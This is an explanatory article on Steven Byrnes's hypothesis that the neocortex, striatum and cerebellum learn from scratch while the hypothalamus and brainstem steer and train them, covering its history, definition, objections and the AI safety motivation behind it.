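# Learning from scratch: does the human neocortex begin without knowledge?

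## The idea and where it comes from

Learning from scratch is a hypothesis about which parts of the human brain work at birth and which must learn before they are useful. It holds that the neocortex, striatum and cerebellum at first produce outputs that help the animal no more often than chance would, and that they acquire all their knowledge within one lifetime. It also holds that the hypothalamus and brainstem work from birth, run the newborn's behaviour, and send signals that train the other parts. Steven Byrnes (2022) gave the hypothesis this form in *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain*. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who works for the Astera Institute, a Californian foundation, and he wrote about the brain because he wanted to know what a machine built on the same principles would be like.

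How a brain begins matters in practice for AI safety. Suppose engineers someday copy the brain's way of learning into software and want the result to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. If the copied part starts out knowing nothing, it contains no concept of Alzheimer's or of a cure for their code to refer to. The concept forms later, during training, somewhere in an enormous store of unlabelled learned patterns, so it is unclear what code would give the system the goal of curing the disease. If the neocortex instead came with concepts in known places, a programmer copying it might at least know where to attach a goal. Byrnes thinks the most important question about any such system is whether it is trying to do something its makers never intended. If he is right about the brain, they have no obvious way to settle that question when they write the program.

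### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons. When these signals add up to enough, it sends a brief electrical pulse along a fibre to other neurons. The fibre meets each of them at a tiny junction called a synapse. Some synapses affect the receiving cell strongly and others hardly at all, and experience changes these strengths. Most neuroscientists think that much of what an animal learns is stored in these changes.

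Artificial neural networks are based on a much simplified form of this arrangement. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of that connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function f. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the unit's output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). The weights do roughly the job that synaptic strengths do in a brain, and a large network has billions of them.

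Training a network means adjusting its weights. To train one to tell cats from dogs, an engineer feeds in a photograph, compares the network's answer with the right one, and uses a learning algorithm to shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. After many photographs, the answers are mostly right, and what the network has learned about cats and dogs is stored in its weights.

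The weights need some values before the first photograph, and engineers normally draw them at random, which is called random initialisation. An untrained cat-and-dog network guesses right about half the time, however clever the layout of its connections. Byrnes compares the neocortex at the start to this untrained network. He does not mean that nothing in the neocortex is innate, and the exact definition depends on that point.

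### The parts of the brain in question

The neocortex is a folded sheet of cells that covers both hemispheres and makes up most of the human brain's visible surface. It is about three millimetres thick and has six layers. Textbooks divide it by function: vision at the back, hearing at the sides, touch and the control of movement in two strips across the top, planning towards the front, and language mostly on the left. Anatomists also use the shorter word "cortex" for the neocortex together with the hippocampus (a curled structure on the inner side of each hemisphere, important for memory) and some smaller areas.

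The striatum lies deep inside each hemisphere, beneath the cortex. Neuroscientists usually connect it with choosing between actions, forming habits and learning from reward. The cerebellum sits under the back of the brain and looks like a second, smaller brain with finer folds. It is best known for timing and coordinating movement, though researchers have also found it involved in language, thought and emotion. Byrnes estimates that the cortex and striatum together make up about 80% of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum about another 10%.

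The remaining parts are small and evolutionarily old. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, maintains breathing and heartbeat, governs sleep and waking, and runs many reflexes. It also has its own circuits for processing sights and sounds and for moving the body. These circuits matter to the argument because something has to control a newborn's behavior if the neocortex does not. The hypothalamus, an almond-sized region at the base of the brain, regulates temperature and hormones and helps control hunger, thirst, sex and aggression. It contains the circuits for many of the body's innate drives, the built-in sources of reward and aversion.

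Byrnes thinks that large parts of the brain learn from scratch. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem and the rest, which comes ready-built, the Steering Subsystem. The exact boundary between the two is a question of anatomy.

### How the idea developed

The oldest part of the idea comes from the American physiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he found that neurons stacked above one another in a cat's cortex respond to the same kind of touch. In 1978 he proposed that the whole neocortex consists of repeated columns like these, all performing the same basic operation. A patch of neocortex would then handle vision or hearing because of what it connects to, without any special machinery for either. Later writers call this idea cortical uniformity. Mountcastle's proposal was about what the neocortex computes, and it left open how much knowledge the neocortex contains at birth.

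Jeffrey Elman and five colleagues came closer to that second question in their 1996 book *Rethinking Innateness*. They were connectionists, researchers who explain the mind with neural network models, and they asked what it could mean for knowledge to be innate in a network. The genes might set the individual connection strengths, the general layout, or the timetable on which different parts mature. Elman and his colleagues thought that the first, which amounts to specifying knowledge in advance, is rare in the cortex, while the other two are common. The psychologist Steven Pinker devoted a chapter of *The Blank Slate* (2002) to answering this line of thought.

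The engineer Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot, brought Mountcastle's idea to a much wider public with his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. He later founded Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex in order to build machines that work on the same principles. In his IEEE Spectrum article, *What Intelligent Machines Need to Learn From the Neocortex*, he expected AI and the reverse engineering of the brain to come together within twenty years. Hawkins directly influenced Byrnes, who gives him full credit for the thought that neuroscience might lead to human-level AI in *Book review*, a discussion of Hawkins's later book *A Thousand Brains*. Byrnes adds that the prominent deep learning researcher Andrew Ng has credited Hawkins with helping to convince him that scaling up one simple learning algorithm might produce human-level AI.

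Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) was an early statement of the idea among people who worry about AI risk. Cannell contrasted the picture of the brain as a general learner with "evolved modularity", the view, popular in evolutionary psychology, that natural selection gave the brain many special-purpose devices. He pointed out that the two pictures lead to different expectations about how AI will develop and how much neuroscience can help, and so to different strategies for safety.

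Byrnes took up the subject in 2019, when he spoke of a "blank-slate" neocortex. People everywhere resent unfairness and take an interest in faces, and it bothered him that general-purpose tissue that learns whatever it meets did not obviously explain these instincts. He proposed that older structures beneath the neocortex hold the instincts and use them to train it. He first gave this role to the amygdala, a cluster of cells known for its part in fear, but later reassigned it to the hypothalamus and brainstem, saying he had been mistaken.

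Byrnes first set out the full hypothesis in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts that he completed in May 2022. By then he had stopped using the term "blank slate" and was warning readers against it. Six of the posts are about neuroscience and the last eight apply it to AI. He has also released the series as a preprint under the same title. The claim has changed slightly since 2022. In the first version, he said that the entire telencephalon (the upper and by far the largest division of the brain), the cerebellum and the thalamus (a relay station in the middle of the brain) learn from scratch, and that together they make up 96% of the brain's volume. In July 2024 he removed the thalamus and a region of the telencephalon called the pallidum, and he now puts the total at more than 90%. In the January 2026 revision, he kept the hypothesis the same but rewrote the discussion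 of plasticity, the brain's capacity for lasting change, and gave a fuller account of who agrees with him.

### Brain-like AGI

In *New Version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes (2026) discusses "brain-like AGI", a form of artificial general intelligence whose algorithm uses the same main principles of learning and thinking as the human brain. Nobody has built such a system. By his definition, its algorithms can do every intelligent thing that people can do, individually or as whole societies. It need not have a body or imitate individual neurons. If some bodily ingredient, such as hormones, turns out to matter for intelligence, he expects programmers to supply a simulated version.

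Byrnes thinks the brain runs a version of model-based reinforcement learning that engineers haven't yet discovered. Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what happens, so that the system does more of what earns a high score. In the model-based kind, the system also learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict the results of an action before taking it. The rule that assigns the scores is called the reward function. In a person, according to Byrnes, the reward function is the innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. In a brain-like AGI, the reward function would be part of the source code, and the programmers could write whatever they liked there.

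A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, also learns from scratch, starting from random weights. Byrnes distinguishes it from brain-like AGI by what it learns from. Developers first train a language model to continue text that people wrote, and he holds that its abilities come "overwhelmingly" from this imitation. He thinks nothing in biology learns that way. A child copies an adult because the child wants to, whereas training turns observed text directly into the model's behaviour, without any desire to imitate. A brain-like AGI would act on motives that developed from its reward function, and it would keep learning for as long as it ran.

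Developers add reinforcement learning to their language models after the first stage of training, and have come to use more of it, so the contrast depends a lot on the word "overwhelmingly". Byrnes still treats language models and brain-like AGI as profoundly different classes of algorithm, and refuses to infer from the fairly obliging behaviour of chatbots that a brain-like AGI would behave well. He also thinks that language models fall far short of the range of human abilities. In January 2026 he judged them nowhere near able, for example, to found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. The definition of brain-like AGI does not depend on whether that judgement remains true.

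### Who agrees and who does not

Byrnes lists supporters and opponents of the idea. He calls the list a caricature, and it consists largely of his guesses about what people would say if asked.

Byrnes counts many connectionist computational neuroscientists as supporters of the hypothesis. Randall O'Reilly is the firmest case, since Byrnes cites an interview in which O'Reilly endorses the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes lists Hawkins and Dileep George, an AI researcher who helped Hawkins found Numenta, as probable supporters because both contrast a "new brain" that learns with an "old brain" that does not. He adds that many, though not all, of the researchers who build computer models of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum design them to start untrained, whether or not the researchers have a view on the hypothesis.

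Hawkins is a less clear case than the list suggests. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins*, he says that language is "sort of built into our brains" and that at birth "we're not just a blank slate". He adds that his group studies only the neocortex and that other parts of the brain matter too. These remarks are compatible with Byrnes's view if what is built in lies outside the neocortex, or if it is a leaning towards certain patterns rather than knowledge. Hawkins does not say which he means.

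Byrnes thinks the closest match in print to his idea is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, a 2017 book by the cosmologist George Ellis and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms. *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* divides the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" parts along a boundary much like his. Ellis and Solms go further than Byrnes by arguing that innate cognitive modules in the neocortex are impossible on both genetic and developmental grounds, while he allows for minor exceptions.

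The opponents are at least as eminent. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, explain human thought by specialised mechanisms that natural selection shaped for particular problems, and Pinker has defended the same approach. Byrnes expects all three to reject the idea that the neocortex learns from scratch, along with Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who models the mind as a set of programs for reasoning about probabilities. Another group agrees that the cortex works like a trained network but thinks that evolution has already done some of the training, so a baby starts with useful weights. This view, which they call "evolutionary pretraining", may be the most direct rival to Byrnes's because it accepts nearly all of his except the starting point.

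Byrnes complains that two papers from 2019 do not even mention the possibility that the cortex and the brainstem differ radically in how much they learn. One is a critique of "pure learning" by the neuroscientist Tony Zador, which drew lessons for AI from how much animals can do at birth. In the other, Blake Richards and 31 co-authors proposed deep learning as a framework for neuroscience.

Byrnes is unsure whether to call the hypothesis mainstream and settles on "not too far outside the mainstream". A commenter under the 2022 post, who argued from the neuroscience literature, told him that his reasoning was controversial by definition because few neuroscientists would follow it without objecting. Byrnes's impression is that most neuroscientists have never asked themselves which parts of the brain learn from scratch. One veteran of the field told him that the question was too reminiscent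 of nature versus nurture, a debate everyone had enjoyed in the 1990s and then grown sick of. When Byrnes asked for an up-to-date reference on the evidence, the veteran recommended a 1996 book that Byrnes had already read.

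## What "learning from scratch" means

Byrnes counts a part of the brain as learning from scratch only if its first outputs are no better than chance and they become useful through learning within the animal's lifetime. A circuit that did nothing until puberty and then switched on, fully formed, on a genetic timetable would be useless at birth but would fail the second condition, because it would not have learned anything.

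An invented example shows how the first condition works. Two programs sort photographs into ten kinds of animal. The test contains equally many photographs of each kind, so blind guessing gets 10% right. Before training, program A scores 10% and program B scores 60%. After training, both score 95%. Only program A learned from scratch, because B was already far better than chance before training, although it learned a lot during training too. We can't work out which program learned from scratch from the final scores, because they are identical. For the same reason, the abilities of an adult brain are little help in deciding whether its cortex learned from scratch.

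By luck, one network with random weights might score 8% on this test and another 13%. If the process that set the weights used no information about animals, the average over many fresh starts will be 10%. A starting score of 60% means that a person or some other process put information about animals into the weights.

For a brain, "useful" means useful for surviving and reproducing. Chance performance is harder to define here than in the photograph test, because the cortex does not pick from a list of ten answers. In practice, a researcher has to look for any useful contribution the cortex makes without having learned it.

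### An untrained network or an unused memory

Byrnes offers two ways to picture the hypothesis, depending on the reader's background. Readers who know machine learning can picture an untrained network.

The simplest example of learning from scratch is a blank flash drive, from which you can't read anything useful until you have written something to it. The hippocampus is a biological example. Recalling past events is very helpful to an animal, but not on its first day, when it has hardly any past to recall. Byrnes proposes that everything in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum is a memory in this sense, though some of these memories are very elaborate. He thinks the neocortex stores a huge web of connected patterns, has powerful ways of searching them, and can use the result of one search to start the next.

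One commenter on *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain* thought that comparing the neocortex to memory undersold it, because the neocortex produces its own structured waves of activity. The commenter preferred to call it a simulator, though one that at first simulates nonsense. Byrnes saw little to disagree with, since a suitable architecture could produce such waves. He also mentioned the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, who thinks that the young brain already has a "preexisting dictionary of nonsense words" and that experience attaches some of them to events. This is compatible with learning from scratch, because a memory that starts out full of random content, like a flash drive full of random bits, is no more useful than an empty one.

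### What can be innate

Byrnes lists four things that the genes can build into a part of the brain that learns from scratch:

- A learning algorithm, meaning rules for making lasting changes to neurons or their connections. "Strengthen a synapse when the cells on both sides of it fire together" would be a simple example.
- An inference algorithm, meaning rules for which signals to send right now, given the present input and whatever the circuit has learned so far. In the artificial unit f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ), this is the instruction to multiply, add and apply f.
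- An architecture, the large-scale plan of which regions connect to which, and where inputs arrive and outputs leave.
- Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. These can differ between regions and change with age, which would produce the "sensitive periods" in which a young animal learns some things especially easily. Chemicals such as acetylcholine can also adjust them from moment to moment.

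A system that learns from scratch can be complicated. Byrnes says that a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 different places would still learn from scratch, although he doesn't think the real cortex is like that.

A learning algorithm also needs something to learn from. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* names three main ingredients of modern AI: architectures, learning rules and training signals. Byrnes's list includes the first two. In his account, the third comes mostly from outside the learner, and the brainstem and hypothalamus supply much of it. The Asterisk article proposes that evolution built many specific training signals that push different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. Evolution could therefore strongly influence what the cortex learns without giving it any knowledge at the start. One area of cortex can also train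 another. Byrnes counts that as part of the architecture, just as an engineer would say that the twelfth layer of a network gets its data from inside the network.

Convolutional networks, a common design for recognising images, show how much a designer can build in without supplying any knowledge. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels, so a layer of 10,000 units that each receive every pixel needs 100 million weights. A convolutional layer can instead slide a single filter of 3 by 3 pixels across the whole picture, which takes nine weights. The filter can respond only to patterns among neighbouring pixels, and it responds to a whisker in the same way wherever the whisker appears. This is a strong inductive bias that suits photographs, and it makes whiskers easier to learn. But a network whose weights are all random will still normally score about 10% on the ten kinds of animal,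 because it hasn't yet learned what a whisker looks like.

Another common engineering practice poses more of a problem for the definition. An engineer takes a network already trained on millions of photographs, replaces its last layer with a new one that has random weights, and trains the result on a new task. At first this network also scores about 10%, because the random last layer scrambles everything that reaches it. Yet it may need only a few examples of each animal to do well, since the earlier layers already contain detectors for fur, eyes and edges. It learns from scratch if we judge it by its initial outputs alone, but obviously not if we compare it with a randomly initialised network.

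Byrnes surely means to exclude a cortex like this, because he rejects evolutionary pretraining. However, he describes a pretrained cortex as performing useful innate behaviours from the start, and the network with the new last layer does nothing useful at the start. The definition should therefore require both that the initial outputs are no better than chance and that the weights contain no useful knowledge that the outputs fail to reveal. Random weights alone are not enough, because some untrained networks give useful responses due to their layout, and a cortex that did this would not be learning from scratch.

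### Blank slates

Byrnes warns against the phrase "blank slate" because of this innate machinery. Zador uses the idea more loosely, saying in his lecture slides that artificial networks "start tabula rasa", as blank slates, and therefore need many labelled examples. That is a fair description of their weights, but it leaves out the architecture and the learning rule, which strongly affect how many examples a network needs.

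Laurence and Margolis (2015), in *Concept Nativism and Neural Plasticity*, point out that a truly blank slate, a mind with no innate structure, could not learn at all, and that all sides have long accepted this. They quote the philosopher W. V. Quine's remark that even the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". On their account, empiricists and nativists disagree about which mechanisms are innate. Empiricists think that a few general-purpose learning systems produce nearly all our concepts. Nativists accept that such systems exist, but think we also have innate concepts, or innate systems that specialise in learning about things such as faces, food or number.

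Byrnes's hypothesis doesn't line up with either side. Suppose the cortex contains a system that can learn only about faces and is useless until it has seen some. Laurence and Margolis would count this as support for nativism, while Byrnes would count it as learning from scratch. The cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms would be an extreme case of the same thing. His hypothesis rules out innate concepts only in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, so it allows an innate predator detector in the brainstem. Much of psychologists' evidence for nativism could therefore be sound without counting against his hypothesis, and an argument against nativism doesn't necessarily support learning from scratch.

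### Nature and nurture

Byrnes thinks it is a common mistake to put every theory about learning on the "nurture" side of the nature-nurture debate, for two reasons. First, his hypothesis still places a lot of innate behaviour in the brainstem and hypothalamus. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another circuit that makes them run away.

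The second reason is that an animal can learn from scratch without learning about its surroundings. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge how good a song sounds but contains no instructions for singing one. The young bird makes random noises. When one sounds slightly better than usual, the brainstem sends a signal, and the learning algorithm makes that noise more likely. After enough attempts, every healthy bird of the species sings well, even one that has never heard another bird. Each bird learned to sing from scratch and started with only the standard for judging the song, though it would be natural to call the song innate. The example is made up, but experiments on real songbirds inspired it.

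So a behaviour can be typical of a whole species and still be learned. The philosopher Khalidi, in *Innate Cognitive Capacities* (2007), makes a similar point with the belief that water quenches thirst, which practically everyone acquires in practically any environment but which we wouldn't ordinarily call innate. Finding the same ability in every human society therefore doesn't show whether the cortex had to learn it.

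### Plasticity

A third confusion is with brain plasticity. Laurence and Margolis call this a catchall term for the many ways experience, action and injury change the brain. In one of their examples, after the nerve from a finger is cut, the patch of cortex that responded to that finger begins to respond to the neighbouring fingers. As Byrnes describes it, neuroscientists use "plasticity" to mean only that something in the brain changes lastingly, in a specific way and under specific conditions, because some biochemical mechanism triggers the change. Self-help books often present it as a general power of the brain to improve itself.

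In programming terms, this means that the brain has variables whose values can change. Every learning algorithm needs such variables, but so does almost every other program. A video game keeps track of the player's health and inventory, for example, but it isn't learning from scratch when the player picks up a sword. Byrnes uses the term "idiosyncratic mutable variables" for variables in the brain that, like these, have a fixed job.

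Byrnes gives two examples from the rodent hypothalamus. Stagkourakis and colleagues (2020) studied a circuit that makes a mouse more aggressive if the mouse keeps winning fights. Byrnes reads it as essentially a counter, in which each win strengthens a connection and the connection's strength sets how aggressive the mouse is. Pereira-Derderian and colleagues (2016) found a circuit that raises a rat's ordinary appetite for salt if the rat has repeatedly run dangerously short of it.

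Byrnes distinguishes these variables from learning from scratch by how many there are and what adding more would do. A learning-from-scratch algorithm may have thousands or millions of adjustable values, and would probably work better after training if it had more. An idiosyncratic variable such as a fight counter may be a single number, and it's hard to say what scaling it up would mean. He expects a grey area in principle, but says the real examples he meets always fall clearly on one side.

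The fight counter is a harder case than these criteria suggest. A newborn mouse has recorded no fights, so in one sense the counter is as empty as a new flash drive. But the genes have already determined what the count means. The connection leads to the circuits for aggression, and its starting strength produces a sensible level of aggression for a mouse that has never won a fight. In a network that learns from scratch, nothing determines in advance what a particular weight will represent. Whether the meaning is fixed beforehand seems a better test than the number of variables, and it is closer to Byrnes's concern, which is whether a programmer would have anything to attach a goal to.

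The same physical process in a synapse could serve either purpose, so synaptic changes in the hypothalamus are not enough to show that it learns from scratch.

The superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that turns the eyes towards sights and sounds, is another borderline case. It contains three maps, one of what the animal sees, one of where sounds come from and one of eye movements, and these must stay aligned for the eyes to land on the right spot. If an animal wears prism glasses that shift everything it sees to one side, the maps gradually realign. Byrnes says he doesn't know the details, but he guesses that when the eyes jump towards something moving and it doesn't land in the centre of view, the error shifts one map slightly. He suggests that there may be as few as eight adjustable values. That is the right number if one map stays fixed and each of the other two has an offset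 and a scale, both horizontally and vertically.

This mechanism learns from its errors, much as an artificial network does, but its starting point keeps it from counting as learning from scratch. If the maps are roughly aligned from the beginning, the first eye movements will land near their targets, and the colliculus resembles the program that started at 60%. The colliculus would be learning from scratch by the definition if its maps began in a random arrangement, even with only eight values to adjust. Byrnes's statement that the brainstem does little or no learning from scratch therefore depends partly on how well its circuits work before any correction.

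### When is a brain initialised?

Jan, the commenter who had called Byrnes's reasoning controversial, also doubted that the definition makes sense for a living brain. An engineer initialises a network in one step, before training begins. In the comments on *“Learning from Scratch” in the Brain*, Jan asked which moment in a brain's life corresponds to that step. The candidates included the formation of the neural tube (the embryo's first rudiment of a brain), the appearance of the first synapses, the end of the pruning of surplus synapses, and birth. Jan thought that initialisation and refinement happen at the same time, and that sorting events into one or the other is a matter of taste. Learning in a brain also adds and removes connections, rather than only adjusting them. A circuit's activity changes its wiring, which in turn changes its activity, so the architecture is unfinished when learning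 begins.

Psychologists had a similar argument a century ago. In the 1920s, Zing-Yang Kuo pointed out that germ cells never act independently of the embryo's environment, and concluded that the idea of a hereditary trait "serves no scientific purpose whatever" (*The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009). Philosophers have since tried to defend the idea of innateness with better definitions. The entry describes shortcomings in each of them, and also discusses a proposal to drop the distinction altogether.

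Jan is right that there is no such moment, but Byrnes doesn't need one. Even if neurons in a fetal brain fire, grow and change their connections all at once for months, we can still ask whether a useful pattern in the resulting circuit would have formed in the same way whatever signals the circuit had received. If so, the pattern came from the genes and the general course of growth. If different signals would have produced a different pattern, the circuit learned it. Some patterns will depend on both, and Jan could fairly say that classifying them is partly a matter of taste, but other cases are still clear.

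### Knowledge that arrives at the first step

Jan's second objection was that learning seemed to need a head start. Engineers invented convolutional networks, Jan said, because networks without a built-in preference for neighbouring pixels learned to classify images poorly. Byrnes replied that the engineers had only replaced one learning-from-scratch algorithm with another. He favours both learning from scratch and specially designed inductive biases, and sees no conflict between them.

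Jan agreed that the learning rule or the architecture could contain an innate bias even if the starting weights had none. But it is then unclear why it matters that the weights start without the bias, since a learning rule could put it there almost immediately. Jan imagined a rule whose first step sets every weight to its value in an adult brain. A brain with this rule would start with random weights and useless outputs, but after that step it would know everything an adult knows. A less fanciful rule would turn an ordinary network into a convolutional one by setting many of its connections to zero.

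Part of the answer is in Byrnes's description of a learning algorithm as a set of rules for changing neurons or connections "in a situation-dependent way". Jan's rule would install the same adult weights whatever environment the animal grew up in, so it isn't learning in his sense.

Philosophers have a stock example of knowledge gained without learning, a pill that makes you know Latin. *Innateness* uses this kind of case to distinguish "acquired" from "learned", which people often treat as the same. A language that came from a pill would be acquired but not learned. Khalidi also discusses such pills, and proposes a test for innateness that suits Jan's example better. He thinks a mental capacity is innate if it tends to appear in response to input much poorer than the capacity itself. He also argues that we can often compare the two reliably without measuring either numerically.

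Suppose the ten-way classifier starts at 10%, sees one photograph of a cat, and then scores 95% on all ten animals. The photograph contained no information about horses or frogs, so the knowledge must have been in the program already, and the photograph only triggered its use. If the program needed 20,000 labelled photographs to reach 95%, it could well have learned from them. Jan's rule is like the single photograph, because the knowledge it provides is innate and only appears slightly late.

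The distinction therefore still holds, but as a matter of degree. A program that needs ten photographs of each animal is harder to judge than either of these two, because its design may supply some of the information that the photographs don't. The less data a child needs to learn something, the more this problem affects Byrnes's claim. He can reply that a good inductive bias speeds up learning without containing what is learned. That is true of the convolutional filter, but it has to be shown for each case.

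Jan also asked why evolution wouldn't set up the cortex with the idea of a slanted edge, since there have been edges to see for as long as there have been eyes. Like the network with a new last layer, a cortex with innate edge detectors and random connections everywhere else would be useless at first, even though some of its connections would already hold knowledge. Byrnes replies that the fine wiring of the cortex is random in a way that evolution could not have arranged. That is a claim about anatomy, and it does not follow from the definition.

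### Byrnes's test

When Jan asked at what point the brain is initialised, Byrnes imagined that someone eventually writes code that does the same useful computations as the neocortex, and does them for the same reasons. He said that if this code could be a learning-from-scratch algorithm, that would be enough for his purposes, and it wouldn't matter which week of pregnancy corresponds to initialisation.

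Jan first took this to mean that a program might start from nothing and end up in much the same state as a brain. That seemed possible to him, though the program might take longer without the shortcuts that evolution provided, and would lack some of the brain's quirks. Byrnes said this was not what he meant. The neocortex can learn language and a random lump of matter can't, he argued, so there must be some algorithmic explanation of how the neocortex does it. Code that worked on the same principles would need as little data as the neocortex does and would make the same kinds of mistakes in the same situations.

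Jan replied that this sounded more like cognitive science than neuroscience, and required a different kind of argument. A cognitive scientist would propose an abstract system, show that it can do what the mind does, and then match its components to parts of the brain. Jan thought Byrnes had left out the second step. Jan expected the design of such a system to include a lot of genetic information for the cortex. Jan was willing to assume, for a cognitive science argument, that all of this information could sit in the learning rule and architecture, but was not convinced that this was true of the brain. Jan pointed to work on clonally related neurons, which descend from the same parent cell, as a hint that the starting weights may not be random.

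Jan's complaint about the missing demonstration is fair, because nobody has the code needed to carry out the test. But the test does clarify what Byrnes is claiming, and it made the argument more productive. By the end, Jan and Byrnes more or less agreed about what learning from scratch would be, though they still disagreed about whether the cortex does it.

### Learning before birth

Byrnes often says that the cortex is useless at birth, but he calls this an oversimplification in a footnote. A fetus hears sounds, feels the state of its own body, and senses the results of moving its limbs. Retinal waves, which are bursts of activity in the eye before it can see, might serve as practice data for vision. A learning algorithm could use all of this. If program A had seen a few thousand photographs before its first test, it might score 30%, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it had started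 with some knowledge.

This removes the hypothesis's most straightforward prediction. If researchers found a newborn's cortex doing something useful, Byrnes could say that it had learned to do so in the womb. Testing earlier helps only up to a point, because a cortex whose neurons have not yet begun to fire sends no signals, so its output would be no better than chance whether or not the hypothesis is true.

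Some findings would still count against him, such as knowledge in the newborn cortex that a fetus could not have learned. A fetus may learn the sound of its mother's voice, but it can't learn what a snake looks like unless another part of the brain supplies a substitute for the sight of one. Researchers can also block a particular kind of activity in a developing animal and see whether an ability still appears. If it does, the animal did not learn it from that activity. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the circuit may have been learning from the activity or may only have needed it to keep its cells healthy or to release something innate, as the single photograph of a cat did.

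## Which parts of the brain are said to learn from scratch

Byrnes's Learning Subsystem includes more than the names cortex, striatum and cerebellum suggest. He counts the whole cortex, including the areas that process smell. By striatum he means what some anatomists call the extended striatum. It includes the caudate and putamen, which make up the striatum in most textbooks, as well as the lateral septum and the nucleus accumbens, a region that neuroscientists link with reward. In this scheme the amygdala is partly cortex and partly striatum, so Byrnes now includes it in the Learning Subsystem, although in 2019 he had placed the instincts there.

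Byrnes estimates that these learning regions make up about nine tenths of the human brain by volume. The rest consists of the hypothalamus, the brainstem, the thalamus and some small structures, such as the habenula and the pineal gland, that he also thinks are ready-built. Volume is a crude measure, since the cerebellum has more than half of the brain's neurons in about a tenth of the space.

Some regions are hard to classify. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes explains that one of the thalamus's main jobs is to run part of the cortex's learning and inference algorithm, but it also does other things. The pallidum lies next to the striatum and receives much of its output. He now thinks parts of it are basically an extension of the brainstem system that keeps an animal awake and alert. Other parts could be counted as inside or outside a learning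 algorithm, depending on where one decides the algorithm ends. Suppose a trained network sends its answer through a fixed circuit that reverses the sign. The wiring is consistent with calling that circuit either the network's last step or the first piece of machinery that the network controls.

Because of these doubts, Byrnes dropped both regions from his list in 2024 and lowered his total. He stopped claiming that the thalamus learns from scratch, but did not conclude that it is innate. The olfactory bulb, where signals from the nose first reach the brain, is a possible exception in the other direction. It grows from the same embryonic tissue as the cortex but reportedly works more like the thalamus, and Byrnes is willing to treat it as an exception.

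This boundary doesn't match the usual anatomical divisions, which are based on development and evolution. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard scheme, which pairs the striatum with the pallidum and the thalamus with the hypothalamus. Byrnes splits the first pair and is undecided about half of the second. An anatomical map therefore can't confirm his division, which would require finding out how each part works and how it came to work that way.

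### Rules that someone has to write down

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes explains the Steering Subsystem using the software engineering term "business logic", which means the part of a program that carries out the particular rules of a business. In his made-up example, tax software attaches two extra forms if a company is in California or Texas, and another form if its ledger reaches $500,000. These rules can't be derived from a general principle, so a programmer has to write each one.

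He thinks the genome has to encode many rules of this kind, such as which muscles to contract and which hormones to release in order to vomit. Some rules have several consequences. An underfed animal should feel hungry, and its cortex should start receiving reward for getting food. The animal should also become less fertile, grow more slowly and feel less pain.

Even a reflex that looks simple can need a complex neural circuit. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, describe how a circuit in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, controls swallowing by activating dozens of muscles in the head in a precise order. The circuit also has to adjust to the animal's breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway, and to what is already in the mouth and stomach. An animal would probably choke before it could learn to do this by trial and error.

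The Steering Subsystem also sends training signals to the Learning Subsystem, which is the reason for its name. Byrnes uses this to explain why people and squirrels learn such different things with what he thinks are roughly similar learning algorithms. In his deliberately oversimplified version, a human brainstem sends a reward for high social status and a squirrel's brainstem sends one for burying nuts in the autumn. Similarly, engineers can train one algorithm to play either chess or Go by changing the data and the reward.

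Some direct evidence suggests that particular cells below the cortex produce particular drives. Chen and Macosko cite experiments in which researchers brought on thirst, itch or nausea in rodents by stimulating specific groups of cells. Doctors have reported despair, shame and extreme generosity in patients whose midbrain or hypothalamus was electrically stimulated. The human cases are harder to interpret, because the patients' cortex may have supplied much of what they felt. These cases still show that a signal starting in these small regions can change what a person cares about, at least for a while.

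### Why there are two visual systems

Mammals process vision in both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus. They also process taste in both the cortex and the medulla, and Byrnes thinks the same is true of smell. In *The Accidental Mind*, the neuroscientist David Linden treats this duplication as a prime example of the brain's clumsy design. Byrnes replies that he would put two sensory systems into an artificial general intelligence on purpose.

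His reason is clearest in the case of the mouse's innate bird detector. It responds to a dark shape that grows quickly in the upper part of the mouse's view, which is often a bird coming down. A mouse that had to learn to detect birds from experience might be killed before it learned.

If the visual cortex learns from scratch, the genes can't use it as the detector for expanding dark shapes. Its neurons may never learn to respond to those shapes, and if some do, they may be different neurons in each mouse, so the genes couldn't specify a connection from them. A detector that always grows in the same place in the colliculus avoids this problem. But a mouse's ancestors could not have evolved detectors for many other things worth recognising, such as the smell of one particular tree. For these, an animal needs a system that can learn any pattern it meets.

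This explains the duplication well, but it assumes that the cortex learns from scratch, so the duplication is only modest evidence for that assumption. A simpler explanation is speed. The Asterisk article points out that the colliculus can respond before the cortex has finished processing a scene, and that alone could make a second visual system useful, even if the visual cortex had its own innate bird detector.

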